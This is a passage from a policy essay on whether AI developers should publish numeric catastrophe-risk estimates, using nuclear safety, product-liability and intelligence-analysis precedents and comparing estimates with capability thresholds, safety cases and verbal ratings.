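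The group couldn't determine whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it concluded that the error ranges were "greatly understated", partly because the study had been unable to quantify failures with a common cause. If two pumps each fail once in 1,000 demands and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands. If a fire disables both once in 10,000 demands, the double failure is about 100 times more likely than that.

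In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) accepted these findings. It withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary, which the group thought could give readers misplaced confidence, and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. The figure may have been too pessimistic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, which drew on the electricity industry's own reviews, judged that the average was most likely 12 times too high and the error range 13 times too small.

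The commission told its staff that they could still use the estimates to compare reactor designs or rank possible accidents, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision. Anyone who used the overall results to compare nuclear power with other dangers had to mention the wide uncertainty. The Three Mile Island accident happened ten weeks later, and the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes how the study regained credibility because it had identified key weaknesses in advance.

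The uses of AI risk estimates should be divided in the same way. The worm study found more agreement about ratios than about totals, so ratios deserve more trust. The problem with the executive summary could also arise in the summaries that US state laws require. A rule that required a probability in those summaries should also require its range and basis.

Reporting a range won't guarantee that readers understand the figure. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their figure were about a thousand times lower.

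### The estimate as evidence in court

In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages to people burned in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu. The judge later cut the sum to about $1.1 billion. According to the economist Kip Viscusi, the jury made the award partly because the company had analysed the risk of such fires and the cost of a safer design.

*Corporate Risk Analysis* (Viscusi, 2000) tested whether jurors generally punish companies for weighing risk against cost, using descriptions of accidents given to almost 500 people eligible for jury service. Participants awarded punitive damages more often when the company had done such an analysis, even when the analysis was sound. When the company had put a higher value on a human life, they used that value as a starting point and set a larger penalty. *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*,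 also by Viscusi, found that judges did better than jurors, who made their worst errors in cases with a low probability and a large loss, as an AI catastrophe would be.

This research gives lawyers another reason to advise against publishing an estimate, or to make its range so wide that it commits the company to nothing. *The 6D effect*, a post written for people who work on AI safety, agrees that companies avoid putting dangers in writing, but argues that a single email can make a company more careful because ignoring a written warning is expensive. Ford, for example, lost a case over a fatal crash in a Pinto after evidence showed that its leaders had ignored warnings about the fuel system.

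A developer that gives no number in its official reports can still be quoted in a lawsuit. On 12 November 2026 four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to halt further development, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites a public remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that there is about a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". The plaintiffs also cite Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, which warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The cited passage describes the size of the loss but not its likelihood, a form of disclosure that lawyers may prefer. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

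The legal objection is that a jury may treat a developer's calculation of catastrophic risk as a sign of callousness. It is strong against voluntary estimates but weaker against compulsory ones, because the law would require every developer to make the calculation. Jurors could still punish a company for the result, which is a reason to protect candid estimates.

### Staff time

Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of Anthropic's current safety policy, wrote a personal post about it, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argues that rigid commitments can divert the people who care most about safety into compliance work, while others satisfy the letter of a rule they consider unreasonable. Anthropic's earlier policy required a particular level of security, and Karnofsky worries that the effort to reach it drew attention away from many small, unglamorous improvements. The earlier policy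 also produced stronger defences against people seeking weapons advice from Anthropic's models, which he thinks the company would not have achieved otherwise.

His complaint is about commitments in general, not numeric estimates, and he welcomes the company's Risk Reports, which also take work. Numeric estimates would take more, since a single scenario can take a team weeks or months. A company with billions of dollars in revenue can pay for the work, but few specialists can do it.

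A limit on the estimate would waste more effort. Suppose the limit is 0.5 percent and a developer estimates 0.6 percent by assuming that 5 percent of criminal groups get past the safeguards. Improving the safeguards might take months, while persuading colleagues that the share is really 4 percent might take one meeting and would lower the estimate to 0.48 percent. Staff would spend their time on that argument, and the risk would stay the same. A duty to report without a limit creates much less pressure to do this.

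### A limit as permission

If a government barred any model with more than a 0.1 percent yearly chance of causing a pandemic that kills 10 million people, a developer whose estimate is 0.09 percent could claim to have met its duty to society. Its model would still cause an expected 9,000 deaths a year among people who never agreed to the danger, whereas a surgeon needs a patient's consent even for a much smaller risk.

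Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that limits on risk mostly reflect one ethical principle, which weighs total harms against total benefits. Under a different test, consent, a risk is acceptable if the people exposed to it have agreed to it. The plaintiffs in the November lawsuit reject weighing harms against benefits. They call the odds "intolerably high" and ask a court to stop the companies, whatever risk estimate a company might produce. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a state shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A natural counterpart is that a company shouldn't endanger people on the basis of such beliefs.

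Developers already impose this risk without stating its size, and nobody can consent to a danger without some idea of how large it is. Publishing an estimate is a step towards consent. Regulators can also consider other principles when they design limits. US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits where they endanger people in schools, hospitals and prisons, and nuclear regulators have consulted the public. Lawmakers could also adopt the British duty to keep reducing risks that are already below the upper limit, and add that meeting a limit doesn't excuse a company from paying for harm.

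People in other countries would also die in a pandemic, but they have not consented to a limit set by California or Brussels and have no say over it. This objection applies to any limit, but it is not a reason to keep the estimate secret.

### Risk from many developers at once

Ziosi and colleagues list measuring how frontier AI risk accumulates across the industry as an unsolved problem. Besides the difficulty of adding up reports and choosing a baseline, one company's decisions can change what the others do. Suppose that releasing Model X adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and that two competitors respond by releasing their own models early with weaker safeguards, each adding 0.2 points. Model X's developer would report 0.1 points, although its release raised the risk by 0.5. To include its competitors' reactions, it would have to predict their behaviour.

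Anthropic has tried to address part of the problem. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company aims in its Risk Reports to be fully candid about the overall danger, even where a model adds little to what competitors' models already make possible. But a single company can't do much with that information. Karnofsky argues that while the evidence is too weak to convince others, a developer that slowed down alone might achieve nothing, or even do harm.

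Air pollution reporting is a workable model: each factory reports its own emissions, and a public agency calculates how they combine into smog. Similarly, each developer could report what it knows about its own model, and a government body could estimate the total risk, including the effects of competition. The objection therefore shows that a company's figure can't measure society's risk from AI, but the government body would still need the companies' figures.

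### How the alternatives compare

In 2024, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable". They could define these thresholds by a model's capabilities or by estimates of risk, and developers have mostly chosen capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one developer as saying that no "fixed set of quantitative metrics" can show whether a model has crossed its thresholds, so the company's experts deliberate over the evidence instead. The paper argues that the company should still publish the tests and cut-offs it currently uses.

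A threshold also requires a yes-or-no answer when the evidence may support neither. Karnofsky recalls that in May 2025 Anthropic switched on a stricter tier of safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that the relevant risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A range such as 0.01 to 3 percent would describe that situation better than "crossed" or "not crossed".

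*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments encourage companies to produce and share structured safety arguments. Critics can challenge individual claims in these arguments, as they can with a risk model, but the conclusion can still be less certain than it looks. If the case depends on five independent claims and the reader is 95 percent sure of each, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent.

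Ratings with written reasons are the least burdensome option, but leaving out numbers doesn't prevent false confidence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argues that developers' frameworks, which mostly use words rather than numbers, fail in several places to meet the basic standards of a mature industry.

| Objection | Numeric estimate with a range | Capability threshold | Structured safety argument | Rating with reasons |
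|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sound basis | Readers can see which steps are guesses | The guess is in where the threshold sits | The guess is in how far to trust each claim | The guess is in the choice of word |
| Unlisted dangers | Missing from the total | Missing unless a test happens to reveal them | Missing, though reviewers can ask what else could go wrong | Missing, though the text can mention them |
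| False confidence | High if the range is too narrow | "Below the threshold" sounds safe | "Safe" is the conclusion | "Low" sounds safe |
| Evidence in court | Most exposed | Test results are also evidence | Exposed, because the reasoning is detailed | Easiest to defend |
| Staff time | High | Moderate | High | Low |
| Permission | Only if there is a limit | Yes, below the threshold | Yes, if officials accept the argument | Yes, if "low" permits release |
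| Many developers | Officials can combine figures, with assumptions | Officials can't combine them | Officials can't combine them | Officials can't combine them |

### Probabilities hidden in words

Each of the non-numeric methods depends on a judgment about likelihood. Take a developer that adds no safeguards until its model succeeds in 20 percent of simulated network attacks. Suppose that ten criminal groups would use the model, that real attacks succeed a tenth as often as simulated ones, and that 30 percent of successes cost more than $1 billion. Just below the threshold, the expected number of such attacks is

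10 × 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.06 a year,

or a chance of about 6 percent. Someone who finds 6 percent unacceptable must either dispute one of the inputs or want a lower threshold. Without the calculation, the developer has still accepted some probability but doesn't know which.

Words also hide disagreement. In 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant odds of about 65 percent. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

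A company can find out what its own rating means by asking the staff who chose it whether they would still call the risk from Model X "low" if the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 5 percent, 1 percent or 0.1 percent. If they would accept the word at 0.1 percent, reject it at 5 percent and are split at 1 percent, then "low" at that company can mean anything up to about 1 percent. The company could publish that meaning beside the rating without any new risk modelling.
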